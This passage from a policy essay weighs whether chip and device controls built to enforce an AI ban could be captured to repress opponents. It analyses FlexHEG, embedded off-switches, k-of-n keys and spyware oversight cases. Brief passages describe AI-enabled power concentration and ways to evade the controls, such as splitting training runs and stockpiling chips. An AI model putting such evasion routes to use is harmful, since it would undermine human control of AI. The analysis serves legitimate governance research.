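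None of these researchers studied locks on personal devices, but their findings suggest that *h*, *q* and the length of a dictatorship are linked, since tools that help a regime identify opponents probably also help it last. The model treats the three as separate, so it probably understates the harm from a breakdown, though the evidence doesn't allow a numerical correction.

### Would the enforcers keep the safeguards?

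All of this assumes the safeguards stay in place, but whoever runs the controls could remove them. In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one reader argues that they would. For any plan that prevents an AI catastrophe without concentrating power, the reader says, there is a nearly identical plan that drops the protections and gives the extra power to the governments and companies carrying it out. The second plan prevents the catastrophe just as well, and the people choosing between the two would gain from it, so the reader concludes that it would always be rational for them to choose it.

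1a3orn had made a similar point about zero data retention, the promise that AI companies won't store users' requests. Plan A takes extensive measures to stop either the United States or China from abandoning the limits on AI, including letting each disable the other's chips. It has no comparable way to make either government respect its own citizens' privacy, and neither government has an obvious reason to insist on privacy for the other's citizens. 1a3orn therefore calls the privacy rules "completely detachable" and expects governments to drop them.

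A treaty has a real weakness as a safeguard against a government spying on its own opposition. Treaties usually hold because each side watches the other for breaches that would hurt it, and this spying would not hurt the other side. The opposition would be hurt, but it takes no part in negotiating the treaty.

It is sometimes rational for a government to keep a safeguard. It will want to drop one only if the gain exceeds the chance of being found out multiplied by the damage it would then suffer. That damage can be serious. India's government withdrew its order for a compulsory app within a week of issuing it, and Singapore's government passed a law limiting police access to contact-tracing data after people learned that its original promise was false. An incumbent also has a selfish reason to keep safeguards, because it may lose the next election and its rivals would then control the system.

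These restraints are weakest when abuse is secret, because it is then unlikely to be discovered. They also weaken as democracy weakens, because a leader who no longer expects to lose elections has little to fear from rivals. So the argument is a good prediction for a failing democracy where the controls are hidden, but a poor one for a healthy democracy where they are visible. It is also a reason to distrust any low value of *q* in the model if that value depends on rules the new regime could repeal.

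One of Plan A's authors replied that governments could drop the safeguards from rival plans as well, and he asked critics for a proposal that would stop governments from becoming authoritarian. He also said that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments including some real democracies would be far less dangerous than a single global dictator, even if the group behaved badly. The reader answered that voters could in theory insist on safeguards, but he was very pessimistic about this happening in the United States.

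### Could severe controls make tyranny permanent?

Some critics of chip controls fear that they could lead to permanent tyranny, not just occasional abuse. Computing is becoming an input to nearly everything people do, so whoever decides which computers may run would hold unusual power. A would-be dictator who inherited that power might use it to prevent any future opposition. Some of these critics consider that outcome at least as bad as extinction.

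They also reject the comparison with nuclear materials. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. A computer chip is itself the general-purpose product, so an inspector may have to look at what someone is doing with it to learn whether the purpose is forbidden. This objection is strongest for allow-lists and workload reports, and hardly applies to a chip that is simply bad at training AI.

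Fear of capture is more reasonable now because more governments are becoming autocratic than at any earlier time V-Dem has measured, and any controls introduced now would be available to them. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. In 32 of the 44, governments had turned to media censorship, and in 30 they were repressing civil society.

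The abuse figures are little guide to how often abuse would become permanent. If one case in 20 did, a number chosen only for illustration, the starting values would imply a 1.6% risk of lasting tyranny from controls kept for 30 years (32% × 5%). Someone who thought lasting tyranny as bad as human extinction should accept the controls only if they reduced the risk of extinction by more than 1.6 percentage points. Many supporters of a ban believe the reduction would be far larger. People who put the risk of extinction from AI at a fraction of a percent should reject the controls on these numbers.

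The one-in-20 figure could easily be too high. Poland's Law and Justice party bought Pegasus and still lost power in 2023. Feldstein and Kot also record accusations that a former president of Panama used Pegasus against political enemies, and his party's candidate lost the 2014 presidential election. Surveillance tools have not yet made an elected government unbeatable. But both of these governments still had to win elections, and neither could switch off its opponents' computers.

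Supporters of controls make the broader argument that leaving AI uncontrolled may concentrate power even more. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this might happen if AI matched people at most cognitive work. A few companies could control much of the world economy and merge with the security services of the United States and China. They could then punish a disfavoured firm by cutting off its access to AI, much as critics fear could happen with a licensed off-switch.

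Carvalho's second mechanism is that rulers could come to need other people less, whether or not a few companies stay ahead. Rulers have always needed others to work and fight for them, which gave those people some bargaining power. If machines could do both, rulers would have less reason to tolerate elections, public education or welfare. Carvalho calls the whole scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and gives no probability for it.

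If he is right, two risks of tyranny need to be compared, and the model covers only one. That is a good argument for controls on data centres, where the most powerful systems run, but it less clearly supports controls on personal devices. A government would need device controls only once an ordinary computer could train or run dangerous AI, and by then a handful of companies would find it much harder to keep the technology to themselves. Carvalho's first mechanism would therefore be weakest when device controls seemed most necessary. The second would remain, since cheap AI could replace workers and soldiers just as well as expensive AI.

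## Which technical designs limit what a captured system can do?

The estimated risk of capture depends partly on how easily a new regime could use device controls against its opponents. Engineers can make that harder. They can test a design by assuming that whoever runs the controls has already turned hostile and asking what that operator could still do.

Three proposals are the most detailed. O'Gara and colleagues list general protections against government misuse of AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a specific design, FlexHEG, which seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. The second processor checks what goes in and out and can report on the chip's work or stop it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny locks across each chip, all of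 which need regular permission to keep working.

All three designs are meant for data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that FlexHEG's enforcement features should go only on specialised AI chips, not on personal communication devices. A government that put them in laptops would be going against this recommendation, and some of the protections would work less well there.

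### Limits that nobody can change

Someone who captures an enforcement system can do least with a function that is fixed in the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit how many chips can work together. The manufacturer could seal a fixed set of chips into a pod, where they exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with anything outside. Or each chip could have an adjustable cap on how many others it may connect to, which a regulator could raise or lower. Someone who captured the regulator could lower the cap and cripple a company's data centre, but could do nothing to pods already sold. The equivalent for a laptop is a chip that is bad at training AI.

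The cost to the ban is that a fixed limit cannot follow new algorithms. Suppose the limit is a hundred times below the level that researchers consider dangerous, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, the range that Barnett cites. The margin would last

ln(100)/ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

at the slow rate and about 1.1 years at the fast one. Yet Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with new built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. The limit could be out of date before most chips had it.

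One compromise is a ratchet, which allows rules to become looser but never stricter. Someone who captured the system couldn't use it to ban a messaging app, but an AI ban needs thresholds that fall over time, and a ratchet would block those changes too. The simplest version lets owners decline updates, which means they could also decline a fix for a security flaw.

Another compromise is a baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. It lists things the chip will always do. For example, a chip in a small enough cluster might always run any program. Whoever captured the system could then restrict a large data centre but not a small user. This would protect laptop owners well, but once a single laptop can train a dangerous model, the right to run any program on it would defeat the ban. Petrie and colleagues add that mistakes in a baseline would be hard to correct, since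 nobody could force owners to install the correction.

### Short answers and decisions on the device

A FlexHEG device could confirm that training a model took "less than *X* total FLOP" without revealing the exact figure. It could also check its own location and report only that it is in a permitted area. A captor would learn much less from these answers than from a full record of the chip's work.

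A yes-or-no answer can still reveal whether someone has a particular messenger installed, and 20 well-chosen questions of that kind could tell a million people apart, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Short answers therefore protect people only if whoever captures the system can't change the question. Aarne and Petrie point out that owners would always know what they were confirming and could refuse. O'Gara and colleagues likewise want chips to share information only with the owner's knowledge and consent. A company with lawyers could use that right, but it would have meant little in Xinjiang, where police treated a missing phone as suspicious.

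Short answers also make cheating easier. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer could train several smaller models separately and combine them into one system. Each training run would genuinely pass the test, but an inspector with a full record might notice the pattern.

A chip could apply the rules itself and report nothing. This protects the owner only if the device sends nothing out and whoever captures the system can't rewrite the rules. JingWang, the police app in Urumqi, also ran its checks on the phone but met neither condition.

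To enforce the ban, a chip would have to recognise dangerous work without human help. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is entirely possible. If a chip's owner uses it to search a computer system for security flaws, for instance, the chip can't detect whether the owner means to repair or exploit them.

### Letting outsiders check

O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of any control so that chip owners can check that it does nothing else. The FlexHEG papers require this. Publication may expose trade secrets and help people find ways around the control, so O'Gara and colleagues would publish only the control's design and not the rest of the chip's. Even a published design can hide a flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

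Outsiders also need to know that the chips on sale match the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A government that wanted to spy on 50 opposition organisers would need to alter only 50 laptops, and the chance of catching one would be about 5%. The same proposal would assign devices to customers at random, so it would be hard to get an altered laptop to a particular person unless the government could intercept the delivery.

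An open design shows how a device checks a list of banned programs but not what is on the list. A public log could show that too. The controller would have to publish every rule change in the log, and devices would reject any change missing from it. Web browsers already do something similar with the certificates that identify websites. Someone who captured the system could still ban a messaging app, but everyone could see the entry the same day. In Henan, officials' misuse of health codes collapsed within days because the victims could see what had happened.

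The log would have to be readable, unlike JingWang's list of hashes. But anyone hiding a forbidden model could then read it to learn which versions the authorities have found.

A log of the controller's decisions is very different from a log of what owners do. Petrie suggests that his locks could keep the second kind, a tamper-resistant record of the computations they allow. That record would be as useful to someone who had captured the system as to an inspector looking for illegal training.

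### When the controller is silent

A fail-open device keeps working when it receives nothing from the controller, while a fail-closed device stops. To disable an organiser's fail-open laptop, whoever has captured the system must get an order to it, which the organiser can prevent by disconnecting it. To disable a fail-closed laptop, they only have to stop renewing its licence.

Fail-open controls would take away most of an AI ban's power over hidden data centres, because a smuggler can disconnect too. Petrie and colleagues say an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip.

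Petrie's embedded off-switch is strictly fail-closed, so a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed. The chip contains many locks, each of which generates a random number that the owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the lock checks the signature and adds to its allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, the lock stops doing a small but essential job, such as routing data from one part of the chip to another. Ten thousand locks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, but to use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. This protection has a political drawback, because a captured chip would be as hard for a dissident to unlock as for a smuggler.

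Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop the chip, but the chip loses whatever remains of its licence when it loses power. That matters little in a data centre that runs day and night. A laptop built this way would need new permission every time its owner switched it on, so a captor could disable most people's laptops overnight, whatever the length of the licence.

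The off-switch does prevent a captor from installing a new key with a software update, because the public keys that its locks use to check licences are part of the circuit. For the same reason, nobody could replace a key that a captor had obtained. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips, but he leaves open who should hold the keys. He also says that future versions might license only particular models or approved workloads, which would turn the off-switch into an allow-list.

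A less severe design would have the device fall back on a baseline ruleset when its licence expired. A laptop might then lose the ability to train AI but keep its browser and messaging apps, so whoever had captured the system would gain little by refusing to renew the licence.

Expiry dates can help or hurt a captor, depending on what expires. In FlexHEG, the rules might expire every three months, and the chip would then lock or fall back on its baseline until the owner installed new ones. This would force owners to accept whatever rules the controller had written. Expiry would weaken a captor only if it lifted the restrictions and left the chip free. A similar FlexHEG option lets an owner bind a chip to certain rules for a fixed term. A captor couldn't extend the term on chips already in use, though a new law could force owners to renew. Automatic expiry would also seriously weaken the ban,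 because someone could stockpile chips and wait for the restrictions to end.

### Splitting control between key-holders

Under k-of-n control, an action needs the agreement of at least *k* out of *n* separate key-holders. Suppose a change to the rules needs signatures from three out of five, and each key-holder has a 20% chance of capture, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *j* of them are captured is

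C(5, *j*) × 0.2^*j* × 0.8^(5−*j*),

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from five. For three, four and five captured key-holders, that gives 5.12%, 0.64% and 0.03%. The total is about 5.8%, compared with 20% for a single key-holder.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to force a change through, but easier to block one. The table assumes that captured key-holders all work together.

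| Signatures needed | Chance a captor can force a change | Chance a captor can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

The right number of required signatures therefore depends on whether a captor would do more harm by signing or by refusing to sign. A high threshold protects people when a captor needs signatures to ban a messaging app, but it makes it easier to disable a laptop with a fail-closed licence, because that requires a refusal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. With five such states, all five would have to refuse to stop anyone's chip, but a single captured state could license a forbidden training run.

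These figures assume that the key-holders are independent. If one government can pressure all five, the chance of capture goes back to 20%. Even partial dependence raises the risk substantially. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single crisis captures all five at once, and each also faces a separate risk that brings its total to 20%. The chance of capturing at least three is then about 11%, nearly double the independent figure. Five agencies whose heads all answer to the same president are close to being one key-holder, unless legal duties give them a way to resist.

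### Key-holders in rival states

The obvious way to make key-holders independent is to put them in different countries, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, ideally ones that distrust each other. In FlexHEG's basic version, all members of a small group of major states or blocs would have to sign a new rule. An American president then couldn't add a messaging app to the banned list without, for example, Chinese and European signatures.

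Rival governments cannot be relied on to protect each other's dissidents, however, and two governments could agree to approve each other's bans. Applying the same rules everywhere helps, because a government that approved a ban on an app would also be taking it away from its own people. This would not deter a government that already blocks the app at home.

Sharing the keys also gives each state a veto. If every state must sign, the limits can be no stricter than the most permissive government will accept, and a quick response to a new training method becomes unlikely. If the rules expire, one state could stop every chip in the system by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse version, in which a state secretly bypasses the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign the update that everyone else's chips need.

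They would reduce this danger by letting some of the states extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep the old ones running in some of its data centres. If an extension needed a majority of three blocs, any two could threaten the third. They suggest that the signing equipment might number every signature in sequence to prevent secret extensions, but leave the details to later research.

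A data-centre operator might accept these risks in exchange for a treaty. If the same system covered personal devices, a foreign government could help disable a country's laptops during a trade dispute. Only a baseline ruleset would reliably prevent that.

Two rival blocs of states could also each make their own version of the checking processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then use a secret backdoor in its own processor without the other's help. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which this raises the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10%.

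### What exists and what is only on paper

Some of the components already exist, but in 2025 nobody had reported a working version of a whole system.

| Design | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Signature checks on start-up software | Common on personal computers |
| Paid licences that unlock chip features | In commercial use by Intel |
| Testing an AI model without revealing either the model or the test | Prototype |
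| An add-on that measures a chip's power use | Prototype |
| FlexHEG as a whole | On paper |
| Embedded off-switches | On paper |
| Baseline rulesets on AI chips | On paper |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international system that could pause AI development, describes FlexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". Petrie's paper on off-switches presents a design and analyzes possible attacks, but reports no test results. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of FlexHEG is feasible, though they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules.

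The existing components are also untested for this purpose. O'Gara and colleagues note that engineers usually design chip security to protect the owner from attackers. Chips that enforce an AI ban would have to be secure against the owner too, a possible attacker with physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

The best evidence of how such protections work on personal devices therefore comes from two systems that had nothing to do with AI.

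### Contact tracing on the phone

In 2020 Apple and Google built a Covid contact-tracing system into iPhones and Android phones. Each phone broadcast random codes by Bluetooth, changed them every few minutes, and stored the codes it received from phones nearby. People who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their phones' codes. Other phones downloaded these keys and checked for matches with the codes they had stored. Unlike Singapore's TraceTogether, the system gave the authorities no central record of who had met whom.

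The companies also enforced the limits against an elected government during an emergency. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the official app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to upload a list of the places they had visited.

The refusal also shows that Apple and Google held the power, because nothing in the design stopped them from changing the system whenever they liked. In June 2021, Android users in Massachusetts found the state's contact-tracing software on their phones although they had never installed it. Google said that it had distributed the software automatically and that the software stayed off unless the user turned it on, but Google could use the same method to deliver software that users could not turn off.

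Contact tracing is also an easier problem than an AI ban. Most people who turned it on wanted it to work, and it did no great harm if others left it off. A ban has to work even on owners who try to evade it, which is why its designers want locked cases, forced updates and expiring licences. Contact tracing shows that a phone can do a public job without giving the state a database, but not that a phone can enforce a ban on its owner without giving someone power over that owner.

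### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that American iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. This is an example of client-side scanning, which checks files or messages on the user's own device against a list of forbidden content.

The plan had several of the protections discussed above. The phone would compare photos with the list, and Apple would learn nothing about an account's matches until there were about 30. Customers could avoid scanning by not using iCloud for their photos. To stop a government from slipping political images onto the list, Apple said it would include only images supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions.

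The last protection is a form of k-of-n control. If two organisations each had an independent 20% chance of capture, the chance of both being captured would be 4%. The risk would rise with more organisations, because capturing any two would be enough. Allied governments might also want the same additions. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) points out that the European Union was already discussing scanning for terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse.

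Their main objection was that Apple could reverse its own limits. They wrote that only a policy decision restricted the scanner to abuse images, and that a software update could extend it to text, voice messages and video. The two-jurisdiction rule controlled what went on the list, but it didn't limit who could rewrite the rule. Users couldn't see what the list contained. The 14 authors, who included several of the world's best-known cryptographers, found no version of client-side scanning that would help the police substantially without unduly endangering law-abiding people.

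*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), by two technical directors at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, takes the opposite view. It accepts that these risks have no simple technical solution, but says that they are not unprecedented and that the risk to privacy is "likely manageable in the majority of cases". It argues for judging each scanning system in the service where it would run. That is reasonable when a company can withdraw a bad system, but less reassuring when the system is compulsory, because the government that judges the risk may also be the one that captures the system.

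Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, after protests from researchers, civil liberties groups and customers. *Bugs in our Pockets* came out that October, so it can't have caused the postponement, but it was one of the best-known arguments against the plan by the time Apple abandoned it in December 2022.

Because the scanner never ran, nobody knows whether the two-jurisdiction rule would have held under pressure. But splitting control of the list did not satisfy experts while one company controlled the software that read it. An AI ban that used the same kind of scanner would need to split control of both the list and the software, and Apple would no longer be free to drop the idea once the law required it.

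## Which laws and oversight bodies have stopped abuse?

A technical limit protects people only while the government can't order engineers to remove it. If it can, people depend on courts, regulators, legislatures and companies willing to object. These institutions have often exposed the abuse of spyware, wiretaps and internet shutdowns, but they have punished it much less often and rarely prevented it.

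### Two Greek watchdogs and one trial

In 2022 the Greek financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis revealed that someone had targeted their phones with Predator spyware. Greece's National Intelligence Service had also been monitoring both men. The head of the service lost his job, as did the prime minister's chief of staff, who oversaw the service and was also his nephew. The government denies any wrongdoing.

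Two independent watchdogs investigated the use of Predator in Greece. The data protection authority worked in near-total secrecy for a year, its former head, Konstantinos Menoudakos, said in Dnews' *Ex-Data Protection Chief Criticizes Supreme Court’s Handling of Greek Surveillance Scandal*. His team traced suspicious text messages through the companies that had sent them and listed 115 people targeted with Predator, including cabinet ministers and military officers. Inspectors found the offices of Intellexa, the company behind Predator, already emptied.

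The communications privacy authority, ADAE, investigated more openly and met more resistance. The government accused ADAE's president, Christos Rammos, of "activism", according to a European Parliament report cited by the digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2024). In January 2023, Greece's chief prosecutor issued an opinion that ADAE could not search telecom companies' records for evidence of state surveillance.

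That September a parliamentary body chose several new members of ADAE, including its vice-president. The rules required the votes of three-fifths of the body's 27 members, or 16.2 votes. The government's candidates got 16, and officials rounded the threshold down to 16 instead of up to 17, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Athens Bar Association against Greece* (2025). Opposition politicians said the government wanted to stop ADAE from fining EYP €100,000, the Greek technology site iGuRu reported. The timing fits that claim but doesn't prove it.

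Androulakis won a case in 2024 in Greece's highest administrative court, which ruled that the authorities must tell people why they were under surveillance after the surveillance ends. EYP still refused to give him its reasons. He has since complained to the European Court of Human Rights, saying that EYP destroyed his file. ADAE responded that informing him was not its job, according to Dnews' *Greek Authorities Face Scrutiny at Strasbourg Court Over Opposition Leader Surveillance*.

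The criminal case did not hold the state responsible. Menoudakos says that the Supreme Court took the case from lower-ranking prosecutors just as they were comparing Predator's targets with EYP's. In 2024 the Supreme Court's prosecutors cleared EYP. The victims' lawyer, Zacharias Kesses, says that EYP and Predator's operators watched 29 of the same people, according to Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026). That would be about a quarter of the 115. An overlap that large needs investigating, even though two spies working separately might pick the same prominent people.

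On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and three other people linked to Intellexa or related firms, Sara Hamou, Felix Bitzios and Giannis Lavranos. It sentenced each to 126 years and eight months in prison, of which they would serve at most eight years, and suspended the sentences pending an appeal due to begin on 11 December 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) calls this the first time a Greek court has held spyware executives accountable for how their technology was used. Dilian says he "will not be a scapegoat", according to The Straits Times' *Intellexa founder says he plans to appeal Greek court ruling*.

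Nobody has stood trial for ordering the surveillance. The Athens court sent the file back to prosecutors to investigate more serious offences, including espionage. In July Kesses asked the Supreme Court's prosecutor to reopen the case against the state. Carassava (2026), in *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission*, reports that Kesses cited an Israeli court filing in which Dilian admitted selling Predator to the Greek authorities.

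In November the prosecutor rejected a separate complaint from a serving EYP officer, saying it contained no new evidence. He also noted that the court had dropped one charge relating to 108 victims because they had not complained within three months, according to Proto Thema's *Στο αρχείο και πάλι οι τηλεφωνικές υποκλοπές από τον Άρειο Πάγο* (2026). Victims of secret surveillance can easily need longer than that to work out what happened. Eight victims are now suing Intellexa and people allegedly linked to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

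Greece also passed a law in December 2022 that lets state agencies buy spyware. ADAE, which investigated Predator, has to draw up a list of products for them. The draft its staff produced in November 2026, four years after the scandal, included Predator, according to Ta Nea's *Το Predator επιστρέφει ως υποψήφιο λογισμικό στην ΕΥΠ* (2026). Being on the list doesn't authorise a purchase, and the entry caused objections inside ADAE.

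### The European Parliament's unused recommendations

The European Parliament's inquiry exposed illegitimate spyware use in at least four EU countries but had little power to stop it. On 15 June 2023 Parliament voted 411 to 97 for a long list of reforms, including an EU law on spyware, notification of people who had been under surveillance, and a laboratory that would examine victims' phones for free. That November it voted 425 to 108 for a resolution criticising the European Commission for failing to follow up.

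Only the Commission can propose EU laws, and by October 2026 it had not proposed one on spyware. *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the Commission considers the existing legal framework sufficient. National governments refused to cooperate with the inquiry, saying that spyware was a matter of national security and none of the EU's business. Sophie in 't Veld, who wrote the inquiry's report, thinks the lack of consequences has made things worse. She says in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) that governments now "feel safe, untouchable".

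In July 2026 Citizen Lab revealed that Pegasus spyware had infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the inquiry committee, in October 2022 and March 2023. The second infection came while the committee was working on its final draft, according to Common Dreams' *European Parliament to Debate Spyware After 'Brazen Targeting' of EU Lawmaker*. The attackers could have read confidential documents. A body overseeing device controls would face the same danger if its members carried the devices it oversaw.

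Governments have made more progress on voluntary rules. In November 2026, 14 countries, including Italy and the United States, endorsed the Pall Mall Process guidelines for spyware companies. Britain and France lead the process. Greece takes part but did not endorse the guidelines, according to a Ta Nea column.

### What a change of government revealed in Poland

Krzysztof Brejza was running the opposition's campaign for Poland's 2019 parliamentary election when someone infected his phone with Pegasus. He says the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years and that state television broadcast altered versions to discredit him. Rijtano reports that Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had requested the surveillance. The governing Law and Justice party won the election, and the spying may have helped, though nobody can say how much.

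Polish institutions did little about this while the party was in power. Judges had to approve surveillance requests, but several later said nobody had told them the agency would use Pegasus. A judge who thinks an agency wants to tap a suspect's calls may not realise that the order will also expose a decade of messages.

After Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, the new government could open the files. In April 2024 Adam Bodnar, the justice minister and prosecutor general, told parliament that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Outsiders had identified only a handful of them. Prosecutors began to notify some of them, and parliament set up a committee of inquiry. Some of the 578 were suspected of serious crimes, so not all of them were political targets.

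Punishment has been much slower. In September 2024 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, most of whose judges were chosen by the Law and Justice party, ruled that the parliamentary committee investigating Pegasus was unlawful. Several former officials then refused to testify. The former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, whose ministry's fund for crime victims had paid for Pegasus, got asylum in Hungary in January 2026. Rijtano finds that no European spyware case outside Greece has yet led to a criminal conviction.

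The Polish case suggests that abuse is easier to expose once the incumbent has lost an election. But that does little to help someone whose laptop the authorities disabled before the vote. Exposure also depends on the outgoing government leaving records, so a log that officials can't delete is valuable even if nobody can read it at the time.

### American spyware rules and the president

The United States did more against commercial spyware than most countries between 2021 and 2024. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and its competitor Candiru on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. In March 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a serious risk to national security or that foreign governments have misused, for example against activists.

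The order had some effect. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, signed its contract with Paragon in September 2024, and within weeks the government stopped the work to check whether the contract complied with the order. But the Trump administration let the contract go ahead in August 2025, although the order was still in force. By then an American private equity firm owned Paragon, so foreign ownership of the supplier was no longer a possible objection.

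Executive Order 14093 restricts federal agencies' use of commercial spyware that threatens the American government or is likely to be misused by foreigners. It has no test for misuse by American agencies at home, so a product could pass even if ICE planned to use it on protest organisers. Warrant requirements and the Constitution would still restrict ICE, but the order would add little.

Other restrictions have also weakened. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had bought a controlling stake, and it soon appointed Trump's former ambassador to Israel as chairman. NSO stayed on the Entity List after the purchase, but its new owners have an obvious interest in getting it removed. Panagiotopoulos reports that the administration lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa in December 2025, and that Candiru's new American owners had not got it off the Entity List by April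 2026.

An executive order was a useful restraint for about two years. A president can write one without Congress, but the next president can repeal it or interpret it loosely. A limit in statute is harder to undo. Removing the Chip Security Act's exclusion of personal devices, for example, would at least require a vote in Congress.

### Improper searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. Americans write to foreigners, so the collection contains many Americans' messages too. The FBI may search it for an American's name if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

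A special court supervises the programme. One of its opinions, released in May 2023, revealed that the FBI had broken this rule more than 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021. Agents had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. An analyst had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Government lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had a sufficient link to foreign influence.

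These searches resemble what critics fear from AI enforcement. Congress created a power for use against foreigners, and officials used it to look up protesters and political donors. There is no sign that the White House ordered them to. Many of the searches seem to have resulted from carelessness and a badly designed system that included Section 702 data in agents' searches by default.

The remedy was partly technical. From 2021 the FBI required agents to opt in to searching the data and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. According to the government's annual transparency reports, the FBI's searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. Nearly 2 million of the first year's searches concerned a single hacking investigation, so the improvement is smaller than the totals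 suggest, though still large.

The law's expiry date probably helped, because Section 702 lapses unless Congress renews it and the FBI knew it would have to defend the programme in 2023. In April 2024, Congress wrote several of the FBI's changes into law and renewed the power for only two years. A proposal to require a warrant for most searches for Americans' communications failed in the House of Representatives by a vote of 212 to 212.

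The people who oversee the programme are easier to remove than its rules. In 2023, a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, recommended requiring court approval to search the programme's data for Americans. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all three of the board's Democratic members. That left one member out of five, too few to open new investigations or issue official reports. A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were illegal, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

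### WhatsApp's six years in court with NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that because it worked for foreign governments, it shared their immunity in American courts. The courts rejected this argument, but resolving it took more than three years. In December 2024 a federal judge found NSO liable for hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service.

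In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of responding to the attack and $167,254,000 to punish NSO. That October the judge decided that the punishment could be no more than nine times the compensation:

9 × $444,719 ≈ $4.0 million.

The reduction probably mattered less to NSO than the permanent injunction the judge issued at the same time, which bars the company from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO had said that such an order could put it out of business. It has appealed.

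The suit is the best example in this section of a private party restraining a spyware company. It also forced NSO to disclose how Pegasus worked. But none of the damages were for the people whose phones NSO's customers had attacked, and the injunction doesn't protect users of other apps. Few victims could pay for six years of litigation against a company that governments want to protect.

WhatsApp won because NSO had broken into its service without permission. If a law required a control in every phone, a company could not make that complaint when an official used the control. The law would need to give companies and phone owners a separate right to sue over misuse.

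### Court rulings against shutdowns

The Indian government cut off communications in Kashmir in August 2019, when it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown in the Supreme Court. In January 2020 the court ruled that the constitution protects free speech and business on the internet. It said the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely, and had to publish its orders, keep them proportionate and review them regularly. But it did not order the government to reconnect Kashmir, and high-speed mobile internet did not return throughout the region until February 2021.

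Officials have often ignored the ruling. A parliamentary committee found in December 2021 that neither the home ministry nor the telecommunications department kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered. Access Now counted 109 shutdowns in India in 2020 and 116 in 2023. The government limited each order to 15 days but didn't limit the number of consecutive orders. In 2023 the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of seven months by renewing short orders.

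The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has declared internet shutdowns illegal. It ruled against Togo in 2020 over a shutdown during protests, against Nigeria in 2022 over its ban on Twitter, against Guinea in 2023 and against Senegal in 2025. In the Togo case, the court awarded a small sum to each group that had sued and told the government not to shut down the internet again. In 2025, Togo throttled the internet for two months after new protests.

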